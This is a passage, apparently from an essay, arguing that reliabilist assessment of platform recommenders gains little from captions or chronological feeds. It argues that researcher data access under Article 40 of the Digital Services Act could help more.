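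The remedies that users see help reliabilists least, because reliabilists need to know how often people end up valuing what a service recommends, and neither a caption nor a chronological feed supplies that figure. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could help them more. It lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study the risks those platforms pose, so outsiders could measure some of these recommenders' effects on people without asking the companies to explain individual picks.
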